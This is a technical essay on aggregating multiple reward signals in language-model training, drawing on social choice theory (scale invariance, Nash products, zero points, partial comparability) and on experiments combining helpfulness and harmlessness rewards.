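Verbal ratings usually give only an order, which is less information than scale invariance assumes. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) discusses surveys in which people rate their health as excellent, very good, good, fair or poor. Researchers commonly code these answers as 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, but 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would be equally valid because only the order has meaning.

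The choice of coding matters when someone averages the ratings. Suppose half of one policy's responses are excellent and half are poor, while half of another's are very good and half are good. The averages are 3 and 3.5 under the first coding, but 5.5 and 3.5 under the second. A scale-invariant rule doesn't solve this problem, because the second coding is not a multiple of the first.

Raters' grades can still be compared directly if everyone means the same thing by "good", even when the distances between grades mean nothing. Balinski and Laraki's method of *majority judgment*, which Morreau and Weymark discuss, uses only these comparisons between grades. It ranks options by their median grade, and breaks ties by removing the median grade from each tied option and comparing the medians of the remaining grades.

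A pass-or-fail check is simpler because it has only two values. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the average over many responses is the pass rate, which has a natural zero (no response passes) and a natural maximum (every response passes). Recording a pass as 10 would change the scores but not the pass rate. A token count also has a natural zero, the empty response, and its unit is fixed once the developer chooses a tokeniser, the program that splits text into pieces.

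| Signal | What determines the zero | What determines the unit | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward inferred from error-free behaviour | Nothing | Nothing | Many changes to the rewards for single steps |
| Bradley–Terry reward, one rater | Nothing, separately for each prompt | The rater's consistency, plus regularisation | Whether inconsistency means weak preference |
| Bradley–Terry reward, pooled raters | Nothing, separately for each prompt | Consistency and disagreement together, plus regularisation | How strongly each group cares |
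| Sign estimator, linear utilities | Nothing | Nothing | The size of every gap, up to one common factor |
| Verbal rating | Nothing | Nothing | All distances between grades |
| Pass-or-fail check | No response passes | The difference between no passes and all passes | How much a pass is worth |
| Token count | The empty response | One token | How much a token costs |

The last two rows show that a signal can have a clear unit of measurement without having a clear unit of value. People can agree that a response has 3,072 tokens and still disagree about how many correct answers are worth giving up to shorten it. Adding a length reward to a correctness reward requires an exchange rate between the two, which a token count doesn't provide, however precise it is.

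### Why even a common change of unit can matter

Multiplying every signal by the same number leaves the sum's ranking of policies unchanged, so a developer might expect this change at least to be harmless. It is not harmless when training also penalises distance from the reference model. A common objective is the policy's average reward minus β times its *KL divergence* from the reference model, a measure of how far the policy's response probabilities have moved. For each prompt, the best policy under this objective gives a response y a probability proportional to

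reference probability of y × e^(reward of y / β).

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, their rewards differ by 1, and β is 1. The best policy then chooses the better response 73% of the time. If every reward doubles, this rises to 88%, as if the developer had halved β. The unit of the total reward therefore determines how much departure from the reference model a point of reward can justify in training. Adding a constant to all rewards for one prompt doesn't change the best policy, because it multiplies every response's weight by the same factor.

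Aouad and colleagues note that knowing utility up to a positive factor is enough to determine the class of policies that this kind of training can produce. A developer who doesn't know the factor can still produce every policy in the class by varying β, but doesn't know which β gives which policy.

The Nash product can have the same problem. If the objective is the product of two rewards minus the penalty, doubling one reward doubles the product, which has the same effect as halving β. Taking the logarithm of the product avoids this, because doubling a reward then adds the same constant to every response's score. Without the penalty, the product and its logarithm would rank policies identically.

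### Two arguments for scale invariance

Suppose a signal's unit is arbitrary. The main argument for scale invariance compares two developers who record the same preferences in different units. Their numbers differ but describe the same facts, just as an object's weight is the same in grams and kilograms. If an aggregation rule ranks policies differently for the two developers, the difference can only come from their choice of units, which shouldn't affect a ranking meant to reflect which policy is better.

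People also defend scale invariance by arguing that large numbers shouldn't dominate small ones. A correctness reward with a wide range can overwhelm a format reward with a narrow one, and a rater who controls their own scale could exaggerate to get their way. This concern is about influence and would remain even if every unit were meaningful.

Scale invariance does little to prevent one signal from dominating. A rule that multiplies the tenth power of one reward by another reward is scale invariant, but the first reward nearly always determines the result. Even the plain product gives more influence to signals whose values vary by larger ratios. If safety ranges from 0.01 to 1 and helpfulness from 0.5 to 1, safety can change the product by a factor of 100 and helpfulness only by a factor of 2. Someone who wants to limit each signal's influence needs a condition that restricts influence directly.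 So the case for scale invariance depends on the argument from notation.

### A new unit or a stronger preference

Morreau and Weymark accept that a change of notation alone shouldn't affect the ranking, but deny that scale invariance follows. Someone's numbers could double because the unit was halved or because the quantity being measured doubled. Scale invariance requires the same ranking in both cases. Morreau and Weymark credit this point to Amartya Sen, who made it in 1977 about a doubling of everyone's welfare.

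Their example has two people and two options, x and y. On a scale that both people share, x gives them 40 and 70, and y gives them 50 and 50. Suppose society adds up welfare when everyone has at least 25, but otherwise prefers the option whose worst-off person is better off. Everyone has more than 25, so x wins by 110 to 100. If everyone's welfare is halved, x gives them 20 and 35, and y gives them 25 and 25. One person under x now has less than 25, so society compares the worst-off people and prefers y, by 25 to 20.

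Finally, someone halves the unit of measurement. The numbers return to (40, 70) and (50, 50), and the minimum becomes 50. This changes nobody's welfare, so y should still win. But if one fixed ranking of lists has to cover all cases, x must win, because the numbers are the same as at the start. Morreau and Weymark suggest reading the numbers as life expectancies, first in years and then in half-years. A society could reasonably treat a life of 40 years differently from one of 40 half-years.

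Their solution is to give the aggregation rule the scales as well as the numbers. The rule must then give the same ranking when the numbers and scales change together, but the ranking may change when only the numbers do. In the three-policy example, suppose rater 2's scores double from (2, 5, 6) to (4, 10, 12). If the scores come with a note that one old point now equals two new ones, the rule can convert them back and rank X first by the sum, as before. If the scale is the same and rater 2 now cares twice as much, the rule can use the new scores as they are and rank Y first. Such a rule does not depend on either developer's notation, but it is not scale invariant in the sense the product theorem requires.

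This undermines one step in the derivation of the product. The proof divided the first signal by 2 and the second by 6, then used symmetry to conclude that (1, 1.5) ties with (1.5, 1). But after the division, one unit of the first signal equals 2 old points and one unit of the second equals 6, so swapping the numbers is like replacing 1 metre and 1.5 feet with 1.5 metres and 1 foot. Morreau and Weymark's version of symmetry requires swapping the scales along with the numbers, so the tie no longer follows.

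Deriving the sum from zero invariance has the same weakness, because the derivation also shifts each signal separately and then swaps the results. More generally, Morreau and Weymark show that for one set of scales, a developer may choose any ranking of lists that meets the other axioms. The invariance condition then only determines how to translate that ranking to other scales.

None of this tells a developer how to compare two signals. Morreau and Weymark assume that each scale comes with an interpretation that gives its numbers meaning, but they don't specify where it comes from. For some reward signals, a developer can provide one. If a reward model's fitted gaps double after someone weakens the regularisation, the developer knows that the raters haven't changed. If the gaps double with the same fitting procedure but new raters, the new raters are probably more consistent, which may or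 may not mean that they care more. For a reward model downloaded without documentation, the developer may have no basis for an interpretation.

### Welfare without numbers

Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, takes the objection further by removing the numbers. He treats a person's degree of well-being, like their mass, as something other than a number, and describes aggregation rules directly in terms of these degrees and the relations between them. The relations might be only an order or might include comparisons between differences. In this framework nothing corresponds to a change of unit, so doubling everyone's well-being is always a real change, and requiring the ranking to stay the same is a substantive ethical claim.

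He gives several examples of rules that break an invariance condition without using any information that is supposed to be meaningless. One rule first counts the people above a certain level of well-being, which requires only the order of levels. Similarly, a rock collector can reject every mineral below a certain hardness using the Mohs scale, which also records only order.

Another example is a rule that gives diminishing weight to gains. It adds up −e^(−v/λ), where v is each person's well-being and λ is a fixed amount of well-being. If half the people have λ/2 and the other half have 2λ, the average term is −0.371, which is worse than the −0.368 when everyone has λ. Halving everyone's well-being reverses the order, with the unequal distribution scoring −0.573 and the equal one −0.607. The rule still makes sense without a special unit. Nebel compares λ to the constant in a law of radioactive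 decay, a length of time that a physicist can express in seconds or minutes.

Of his rules, *interval-weighted summation* is the most useful for reward signals. It divides each person's gains and losses by a benchmark difference chosen for that person, then adds the results. For reward signals, each benchmark could be the gap between that signal's scores for two sample responses that the developer keeps for this purpose.

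Suppose the benchmark gap is 2 points for rater 1 and 1 point for rater 2. Moving from Y to X raises rater 1's score by 4 points, or two benchmark gaps, and lowers rater 2's score by 3 points, or three benchmark gaps, so Y ranks above X. If a change of unit doubles all of rater 2's scores, the benchmark gap doubles too, and the loss is still three benchmark gaps.

Unlike range normalisation, this rule can satisfy independence, because removing Z does not change a benchmark taken from two stored responses. It avoids the impossibility results because it uses an extra input. The developer still has to decide whether one benchmark on correctness should count as much as one benchmark on format, and a poor choice of sample responses will give one signal too much weight.

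Whether such comparisons have an independent basis is a separate question. In *Extensive measurement in social choice*, Nebel recounts that Kenneth Arrow said he would like to be a utilitarian but didn't know what objects he would be adding. Lengths can be added because two rods laid end to end form a longer rod. Well-being may be additive in a similar way if people can rank sequences of experiences. Nebel proves that even then, without comparisons between people, no rule that satisfies Pareto and a weakened form of independence can treat people anonymously. Similarly, measuring each reward signal better doesn't remove the need for an exchange rate between signals.

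### Replies in defence of invariance

Defenders of scale invariance can respond by adopting it as a general principle about real changes in well-being. Nebel formulates this principle as *automorphism invariance*. An automorphism replaces each level of well-being with another while preserving all the relations between levels. For example, doubling every level preserves their order and ratios. The principle requires the ranking to stay the same after any such replacement.

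One argument for scale invariance is that if we know how well off people are only by comparing them with each other and with other possibilities, we can't detect a change that preserves all those comparisons. If a rule's ranking depends on such a change, nobody can know that ranking. Nebel replies that the correct ranking need not be fully knowable, and that axioms such as Pareto would still rank many pairs of outcomes. We might also judge one outcome better before we know everyone's exact level, and use that judgment to work out the levels.

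A stronger version of the argument is that there is no difference to detect. Some philosophers of physics hold that it makes no sense to suppose everything has twice its actual mass, because the relations between masses would be the same. But that argument relies on known physical laws, under which the doubling would have no effects. Nebel points out that in ethics the laws are in dispute. A rule that responds to absolute levels would give us a way to distinguish the original situation from the doubled one. He also denies that two possibilities must be identical just because nobody can distinguish them.

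The defence he takes most seriously is simplicity. A rule that satisfies the principle needs no special levels or benchmarks, which he agrees counts in its favour. He admits that some rules that violate the principle are grotesque, such as one that picks an arbitrary utility function for each person and adds the results. He compares this to ranking objects by the sum of their mass in grams and height in inches.

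These replies have different force when the subject is training a model. Nebel can accept a ranking that nobody knows, but a developer has to compute one, so a constant that nobody can estimate is of little use. But a developer doesn't have to discover the benchmarks as facts about value. If all the signals serve the developer's own goals, the developer is entitled to choose how many tokens one correct answer is worth. Adding correctness and length is then no more grotesque than adding the price of a flight to the value of the hours it takes. The case for scale invariance is strongest when the signals represent different people's preferences and the developer has neither evidence of how strong those preferences are nor the authority to choose for those people.

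### Should equally noticeable differences count equally?

The Bradley–Terry unit may offer a way to compare people, because it measures the same thing in everyone. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth proposed a similar common unit, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can perceive. Psychologists use a similar measure called the *just-noticeable difference*, the smallest change in a stimulus that a person detects with a set probability, typically 75%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% chance of picking the better response corresponds to a reward gap of 1.10, whoever the rater is. So a developer who fits a separate reward model to each rater and adds the raw rewards already counts equally noticeable differences equally.

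Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, give this practice an axiomatic basis. They assume that a person prefers one option to another only if the difference in utility exceeds that person's threshold. For instance, a person may not notice one more grain of sugar in coffee but will notice a spoonful. Their main axiom, Consistency, requires that when only one person's goods change, society prefers an option exactly when that person does, and is indifferent if that person can't tell the difference.

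A gain of one threshold to any one person therefore brings society exactly to its own threshold, whatever the others have. This means each person's threshold must add the same amount to social welfare, so social welfare is the sum of people's utilities, each divided by that person's threshold. Ng reached the same rule in 1975 from a majority axiom, under which society must prefer an option if at least half the people strictly prefer it and nobody has the opposite preference. He calls the result unweighted utilitarianism and Argenziano and Gilboa call theirs weighted, but he explains that they differ only in whether the thresholds are set to 1 at the start.

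Reward signals don't quite fit the original axiom. Ng notes that it assumes people care only about their own goods. Raters, however, all judge the same policy, and almost any change to the policy affects several raters' scores. Ng proposes a version that holds other people's utility levels constant instead of their goods. That version can apply to raters, although he points out that ordinary choice data are then no longer enough on their own.

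Suppose many people each give one cent to the same person. None of them notices the loss, but the recipient becomes rich. Argenziano and Gilboa stress that Consistency doesn't require society to approve the scheme, since everyone's goods change. A rule requiring approval whenever only one person notices a change would also create cycles, because the recipient could be different each time. The Bradley–Terry model has no sharp threshold for noticing a difference, so small losses still count. With a reward gap of 0.01, the rater chooses the better response 50.25% of the time, and a thousand such losses add up to 10 points.

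Sensitivity may not always be the right measure of importance. Argenziano and Gilboa give examples where it seems to be, such as a disabled person who notices every extra hundred metres from the car park, and a poor person who notices the loss of $100 more than a rich person does. But people can differ in sensitivity without differing in need. A typographer, for example, may notice small changes in spacing without caring much about them. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, say that whether individual perceptions can be compared is far from obvious and still much debated, and they name Arrow among the critics of just-noticeable differences.

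A careless rater is the clearest problem for reward models. Suppose two raters care equally about a response's quality, but one reads carefully and picks the better response 95% of the time, while the other rushes and does so 73% of the time. Their fitted reward gaps between the two responses are 3 and 1. If the rewards are simply added, the careful rater has three times as much influence on this comparison.

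Adding the two raters' reward gaps, 3 for the careful rater and 1 for the hurried one, may be exactly right if both are judging the same fact, such as which of two proofs is correct. If the two answers start out equally likely and the raters' errors are independent, the careful rater's verdict multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by about 20 and the hurried rater's by about 2.7. The natural logarithms of these factors are 3 and 1, so the gaps are the correct weights. But if each rater is expressing their own interests, the hurried rater loses influence for a reason unrelated to how much the outcome matters to them. A developer who pays raters by the task, and so encourages them to rush, would also be changing how much their interests count.

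Just-noticeable differences also can't put human raters and automatic checks on a common scale. A program that checks an answer's format gives the same verdict every time, so on a scale based on errors, the gap between a pass and a fail would be infinite, and no human preference could outweigh it.

### When a rough exchange rate is enough

A developer who can't give an exact exchange rate between two signals may still be able to give a range. In 1970 Sen proposed a way to use such a range, known as *partial comparability*. One policy ranks above another if it has a higher total for every exchange rate in the range. If the range is a single number, this is the ordinary weighted sum. If it includes every positive number, little more than the Pareto condition remains. Sen's illustration was Nero fiddling while Rome burned. We can be confident that the total welfare of the Romans fell without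 knowing precisely how to compare Nero's pleasure with other people's losses.

If one of rater 2's points is worth k of rater 1's in the three-policy example, the totals are 9 + 2k for X, 5 + 5k for Y and 1 + 6k for Z.

| Value of k | Order of the policies |
|---|---|
| Below 4/3 | X, Y, Z |
| Between 4/3 and 2 | Y, X, Z |
| Between 2 and 4 | Y, Z, X |
| Above 4 | Z, Y, X |

Y is therefore the best policy for any k between 4/3 and 4. A developer who is confident that k lies between 1.5 and 3 can choose Y without knowing k more precisely, even though that range doesn't settle whether X is better than Z. The developer only needs to check the two ends of the range, because the difference between two policies' totals changes at a constant rate as k changes, so a policy that is ahead at both ends is ahead everywhere in between.

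The range for k could come from the considerations above. Taking the Bradley–Terry units at face value means setting k to 1. If the developer suspects that rater 2 is careless and makes errors up to twice as large as rater 1's, k could be as high as 2. For k between 1 and 2, Z is never the best policy, but either X or Y could be. Evidence on whether rater 2's errors are more than a third larger than rater 1's would help the developer choose between them.

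Partial comparability is less decisive during training, when the developer is choosing among countless possible policies. If the objective includes a KL penalty, the best policy changes smoothly with k, so there may be no wide range of k over which it stays exactly the same. The developer must also pick a single k to compute a reward. But training one model at each end of the plausible range of k would show how much the choice matters, and if the signals rarely conflict, the two models may behave almost identically.

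## The zero point that the Nash product needs

Multiplying rewards gives a ranking that doesn't depend on their units, but only once each signal has a zero point. In John Nash's bargaining theory, the zero is what each person gets if there is no deal. Reward signals don't come with such a fallback, so a developer who wants to multiply them must choose the zeros, and that choice can change which policy ranks first.

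### Nash's bargaining problem

In 1950 Nash described two people who can agree on any outcome from a given set or fail to agree. Each outcome gives each of them a utility, and the *disagreement point* is the pair of utilities they get without an agreement. They can also agree on a lottery, so every mixture of two available pairs is available too. Nash wanted a method that picks one outcome from any such problem and meets four conditions:

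1. No other available outcome is better for both people.
2. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both people get the same utility.
3. Rewriting one person's utilities, including the disagreement utility, with a new unit and a new zero does not change the choice.
4. Removing outcomes other than the chosen one does not change the choice, as long as the disagreement point stays the same.

The fourth condition resembles independence, but it concerns a single choice rather than a full ranking. Only one method meets all four conditions. It considers the outcomes that leave neither person worse off than disagreement and picks the one with the largest product of gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the two people's utilities and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities if they disagree.

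The three-policy example shows why. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the developer can mix policies by choosing one at random for each prompt. The mixture with the largest product chooses X with probability 5/24 and Y otherwise. Its average rewards are 5.83 and 4.375, with a product of 25.5, slightly above the 25 for Y alone.

Dividing rater 1's scores by 5.83 and rater 2's by 4.375 turns the chosen mixture into (1, 1). X and Y then each total 2 and Z totals 1.54, so no mixture of the three totals more than 2. In every such problem, rescaling the chosen mixture to (1, 1) leaves no available outcome with a total above 2. If there were one, a small step towards it from (1, 1) would raise the product above 1, so (1, 1) would not have the largest product.

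Consider a larger problem that contains every pair of gains totalling at most 2. Swapping the two sides leaves it unchanged, so the first two conditions give (1, 1) as its solution. The real problem is part of this larger one and still contains (1, 1), so by the fourth condition (1, 1) is its solution too. The third condition then lets us restore the original units.

### A sum that sets its own weights

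In the rescaled units, the mixture that maximises the product also maximises the plain sum. In the original units, it therefore maximises a weighted sum in which each signal's weight is 1 divided by that signal's gain at the optimum. Here the weights make one of rater 2's points count as much as 4/3 of rater 1's points, which is the ratio at which X and Y tie. If rater 2's scores double, rater 2's gain doubles and the weight halves, so the choice stays the same.

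The same mixture also has the highest minimum in the rescaled units, because a policy that gave both raters more than 1 would total more than 2. So if the developer can mix policies, the sum, the product and the minimum always agree on the best policy in some choice of units. But the developer can't use these units to avoid the product, because finding them requires knowing the optimum.

In training, the weights come from the logarithm of the product. A small rise in signal i's reward rᵢ raises the logarithm by that rise divided by rᵢ − zᵢ, where zᵢ is the signal's zero, so the signal's weight is 1/(rᵢ − zᵢ). Suppose two checks have pass rates of 0.8 and 0.02, both counted from 0. Their weights are 1.25 and 50, so a small improvement on the second check counts 40 times as much as an equal improvement on the first. A large weight also magnifies measurement error. If the second pass rate could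 be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03, its weight could be anywhere from 33 to 100.

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) note in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that the logarithm of the product is also called *proportional fairness*. The name fits because switching from the best policy to any other available policy changes the gains by percentages that add up to zero or less. For example, switching from the best mixture to Z would raise rater 2's gain by 37% but cut rater 1's by 83%.

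### When the zero moves with the signal

Fan and colleagues call the product scale invariant and conclude that developers do not need to tune the relative scales of their rewards. Other papers point out that adding a constant to a signal can change which policy has the largest product. Both statements are correct, because adding a constant can change the result only if the signal's zero point does not move by the same amount.

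If a signal changes from r to ar + b, where a > 0, and its zero point changes from z to az + b, the change multiplies every gain by a and keeps the ranking the same. If the zero point stays at z, the gain becomes ar + b − z, and the ranking can change.

A developer can define the zero point by an example, such as the reference model's score, or type it in as a number. If someone adds 10 to every reward, the reference model's score also rises by 10, but a 0 typed into the scoring code stays at 0. Defining the zero by an example doesn't contradict the impossibility result for rules that ignore both units and zeros, because the rule now uses the example's reward as well as the rewards of the policies it ranks.

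In 1979 Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura used the Nash product to rank options for a whole society, where there may be no negotiation and so no disagreement point to serve as the zero point. They instead measured each person's gains from a state that is among the worst imaginable for everyone, and derived the product from Pareto, anonymity, independence and continuity conditions. Nobody can be worse off than in that state, so gains are never negative.

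The change also alters what the product means. A disagreement point is how well each person would do without a deal, so someone with a good fallback gets more. Kaneko and Nakamura's worst state gives nobody this advantage, but using it requires judging that it is an equally suitable starting point for everyone.

### Candidate zeros for reward signals

The table below ranks the three policies by their Nash products under five choices of the signals' zero points. "Below zero" means that the policy scores less than the zero point of at least one signal.

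| Zeros for raters 1 and 2 | X (9, 2) | Y (5, 5) | Z (1, 6) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0, the printed zeros | 18 | 25 | 6 | Y |
| 4 and 0, from one reference model | 10 | 5 | Below zero | X |
| 0 and 4.8, from another reference model | Below zero | 1 | 1.2 | Z |
| 1 and 2, the worst scores among the three | 0 | 12 | 0 | Y |
| −20 and −20, from a far worse policy | 638 | 625 | 546 | X |

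**The reference model's expected reward** is the closest match to a disagreement point, because users would get the reference model if the developer abandoned reward training. This choice assumes that training should raise the expected reward on every signal above the reference model's, which may be impossible. For example, a reference model that refuses every request could already have the highest possible harmlessness score, so no policy could have a positive gain on harmlessness.

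It also preserves the reference model's biases. In the second row, the reference model gives rater 1 four points and rater 2 none, and the product ranks rater 1's favourite policy first. That would make sense in a negotiation, where rater 1 could refuse a deal and still have four points. It is harder to defend if the raters represent two groups of users and the reference model favours one group only because that group wrote more of its training data.

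Training from this zero also has a practical problem. The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference model, so all its gains start at 0. The logarithm of 0 is undefined, and a small change in one reward doesn't change the product while the other gain is still 0. The developer has to set the zeros a little lower or begin with another rule. If the developer replaces the reference model during training, as DeepSeek-AI did every 400 steps, the zeros change each time, and the ranking of two policies can reverse even if their rewards stay the same.

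**The worst available response** ensures that no gain is negative, as Kaneko and Nakamura's worst state does. Using it requires that we can identify the worst response and that its score is reliable. But a language model can produce endless kinds of gibberish, and a reward model trained on ordinary responses may score gibberish unreliably.

A very low worst score also makes the product behave like a sum. With both zeros at −c, the product is c² + c(r₁ + r₂) + r₁r₂. When c is large, differences in r₁ + r₂ outweigh differences in r₁r₂, so the last row of the table ranks X first, as the plain sum does. One terrible response would then remove most of the protection for low scores that led the developer to choose a product.

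Using each rater's worst score among the compared policies as the zero point avoids extreme values but violates independence. In the fourth row, Y beats X by 12 to 0. Removing Z raises rater 1's worst score to 5. X then has gains of 4 and 0, Y has gains of 0 and 3, and they tie at 0.

A score's own zero is a reasonable zero point when it has a clear meaning, as it does for a pass rate. Multiplying by a pass rate assumes that a policy that never passes the check is worthless, however well it does on the other signals. That assumption may suit a safety check but not a formatting check.

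For other scores, the zero is an arbitrary choice of scale. If people rate responses from 1 to 5, ratings of (5, 1) have a product of 5 and beat ratings of (2, 2), which have a product of 4. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same ratings have products of 0 and 1, so the second pair wins. The zero of a Bradley–Terry reward is even more arbitrary because it can be shifted separately for each prompt, so only the reward of another response to the same prompt can serve as a meaningful zero.

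### Counting up from the worst or down from the best

Even a signal with a natural zero may have a second natural reference point at the top of its scale, as a pass rate does. Suppose one policy passes two checks 90% and 50% of the time, and another passes each of them 70% of the time. The products of the pass rates are 0.45 and 0.49, so the balanced policy wins. A developer could just as easily multiply the failure rates and prefer the smaller product. These products are 0.05 and 0.09, so the unbalanced policy wins.

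Each method can be derived from axioms that include a weak form of independence. Under one such condition, adding an option must not change the ranking of the existing options if no rater likes it less than their previous least favourite. Together with symmetry and weak Pareto, this condition leads to ranking options by the product of each rater's gain over their worst option. The mirror-image condition applies when no rater likes the added option more than their previous favourite. With the same two axioms, it leads to ranking options by the product of each rater's shortfall from their best option, with smaller products ranking higher.

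These two conditions have opposite effects on distribution, though they look equally harmless. Suppose two raters' scores run from 0 to 10, and two policies score (8, 2) and (2, 8). A fifty-fifty mixture scores (5, 5). If we multiply the gains above 0, each policy has a product of 16 and the mixture has 25, so the mixture is better. If we multiply the shortfalls below 10, the products are the same, but a smaller product is better, so the mixture is worse. With shortfalls, a policy that scores 10 with one rater has a product of 0 and ranks joint first, even if it scores 0 with the other.

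The choice between counting up from the bottom of the scale and counting down from the top may depend on which end the developer can identify more reliably. Counting down is hard if nobody knows how good the best possible response is. But a developer who wants balanced rewards should count up even when the top is easier to identify, because counting down favours sacrificing one signal completely.

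### Floors under the scores

If a policy scores 0 on any reward, its Nash product is 0 regardless of its other scores, so developers sometimes set a small minimum for each score. It is easy to miss that this minimum affects how much a higher score on one reward can make up for a score of 0 on another.

Suppose one response has the best score on one signal and the worst on another, so its range-normalised scores are (1, 0). A second response scores (0.3, 0.3), with a product of 0.09. The first response wins if the floor is 0.1, since its product is then 0.1, but loses if the floor is 0.05, since its product is then 0.05.

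All scores below the floor also count as equal, so with a floor of 0.1, an improvement from 0.02 to 0.08 doesn't change the product. Adding a small constant to every score avoids this, but it moves the zero for every response. In the same example, the unbalanced response wins if the constant is above 0.225.

ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team uses a floor in *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system that arranges products, videos and adverts into a list for each shopper. During training, the system samples 32 lists for each request, and reward models score every list for clicks, orders, sales value and repeat purchases. The system range-normalises each score within the 32 lists, replaces anything below 0.0001 with 0.0001, raises each result to a tuned power, and multiplies them together.

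Raising the floor of 0.0001 to a power below 1 makes it larger. If all four signals had a power of 1/4, a list with the worst score on one signal and the best on the other three would get a reward of 0.0001 to the power 1/4, or 0.1, the same as a list with 0.1 on all four. Scores of 0 are common, because range normalisation gives at least one list in every group a 0 on each signal.

The team used the reward models' own scores to compare this product with three other training methods. Relative to the previous system's lists, the product had the largest improvement in orders (31%, against 26% for the next best method) and in sales value (29% against 21%). Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, had the largest improvement in clicks (15%, against 8% for the product). The results varied considerably from day to day, and *OneTrans-GSR* cautions that they don't establish a statistically significant ranking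 of the methods. In a live test, sales value per user rose by 2.63%, but the test replaced the whole list-building system, so it doesn't show how much the product contributed.

### Multiplying before or after averaging

If a policy scores (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often, as in the earlier example of helpfulness and safety, the product of its average scores is 0.25, but its average product is 0. For two signals, the average product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures whether the two scores tend to be high together and is −0.25 here.

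The axioms don't determine whether to average the scores before or after combining them. They lead to a ranking of lists of scores, and the product, its square root and its logarithm all rank those lists identically. These formulas can disagree once a developer averages their values over responses. Suppose one policy always scores (0.5, 0.5) and another scores (1, 1) 30% of the time and (0, 0) otherwise. The second has the higher average product (0.3 against 0.25), but the first has the higher average square root of the product (0.5 against 0.3).

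Fan and colleagues study agents that serve several users over many steps. They take the geometric mean of the users' total rewards in each episode and then average over episodes, because averaging first can make a policy look fair when every episode is unfair. In their example, one policy gives a reward of 1 to one of two users at random and nothing to the other, while a second policy always gives both users slightly less than 0.5. If the rewards are averaged first, the random policy scores 0.5 and ranks above the steady one. If the geometric mean is taken first, the random policy scores 0 and ranks below it.

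Fan and colleagues show that, under this stricter standard, finding a policy whose expected geometric mean is arbitrarily close to the best is computationally intractable in general, even when actions have no random effects. Their proof turns the problem of allocating indivisible items among people into a decision process in which one item arrives at each step and the action decides who gets it. Allocating items to maximise the geometric mean of people's utilities is known to be hard, so finding the policy must be hard too. By contrast, an efficient method exists for maximising the geometric mean of expected rewards.

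The best policy may also need memory. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys dessert for a household whose members have different tastes. Whose favourite it should buy this week depends on who got theirs last week, so a policy based only on the current situation can be far from optimal.

The difficulty is mostly reversed for a language model that writes one response per prompt. The product of that response's scores is just another reward, so any standard training method can use it. The product of averages is harder to optimize, because each signal's weight depends on its average gain over all prompts, and the developer must keep estimating that average as the policy changes.

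Whether to multiply or average first depends on what the signals represent. Multiplying first is a natural choice for safety and helpfulness scores, because an unsafe answer can harm the person who receives it even if other people receive safe ones. If the signals represent two groups of users, averaging first may be acceptable, since some responses can suit one group and some the other, while responses that always compromise might please neither.

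### Multiplying probabilities of beating a reference

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, solve the zero-point problem by multiplying probabilities instead of gains. For each signal, they choose a reference response to the prompt and call a new response good on that signal if a rater would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r and r_ref are the rewards of the new and reference responses and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

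If the judgments on different signals are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability that a response is good on every signal is the product of these probabilities. Wang and colleagues use its logarithm as the reward, which is a sum with one term for each signal:

log σ(r₁ − r_ref,1) + … + log σ(rₙ − r_ref,n).

The logarithm suits training with a KL penalty. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(reward / β). With this reward and β = 1, the multiplier is the probability that the response is good on every signal. The result is the same as sampling from the reference model and keeping only the responses that raters say beat the reference response on every signal.

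In an example from the paper, one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two signals, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. The plain sum of their raw rewards is the same. The products of their chances are 0.81 and about 0.45, so the new reward makes the balanced response about 1.8 times as probable relative to the other.

The independence assumption can matter a great deal. If a response has a 50% chance of being good on each of two signals, the formula gives a 25% chance that it is good on both. The true chance could be anywhere from 0%, if the two judgments always disagree, to 50%, if they always agree. Separate reward models contain no information about how often the judgments agree.

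Unlike the Nash product with fixed zeros, this rule depends on each signal's unit but not on its zero point. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt also raises the reference response's reward, so the difference stays the same. Doubling a signal, however, can change which response ranks higher. Suppose response A scores 2 and 0 above its references, while response B scores 0.6 above on both. The products of their probabilities are 0.44 and 0.42. If the second signal doubles, A's product stays at 0.44 but B's rises to 0.50. The rule therefore relies on the Bradley–Terry unit, in which a large difference can reflect either strong preferences or consistent raters.

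The level of the reference response determines how much the rule rewards further improvement. The logarithm rises almost one for one with the raw reward far below the reference, where the rule behaves like the plain sum, and is nearly flat far above it. Raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its probability relative to another response by only 1.01, compared with 10 under the raw reward. A developer who sets a low reference for one signal therefore makes training concentrate on the others. Wang and colleagues don't weight the signals separately and say that the choice of references plays a similar role.

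### Experiments with products and concave rewards

Wang and colleagues tested their method on helpfulness and harmlessness, using a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and two reward models, each trained on roughly 20,000 human comparisons. The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw rewards, with the best of nine weights. A response counted as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median response on both signals.

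The transformed rewards did better than the weighted sum, both in reinforcement learning and when the experimenters sampled up to 191 responses and kept the one with the highest combined reward. The advantage appeared even for policies that had moved little from the starting model. Those policies have had little chance to exploit errors in the reward models, so Wang and colleagues attribute their advantage to the way the signals were combined. However, the measure of success favours the new method because it measures whether responses are good on both signals, which is exactly what the transformed reward targets.

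The zero point also mattered in a test on helpfulness alone. When Wang and colleagues replaced the reference response's reward with 0 for every prompt, performance fell below that of the raw reward. Subtracting the reference reward without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because adding the same constant to every response's reward for a prompt doesn't change the best policy.

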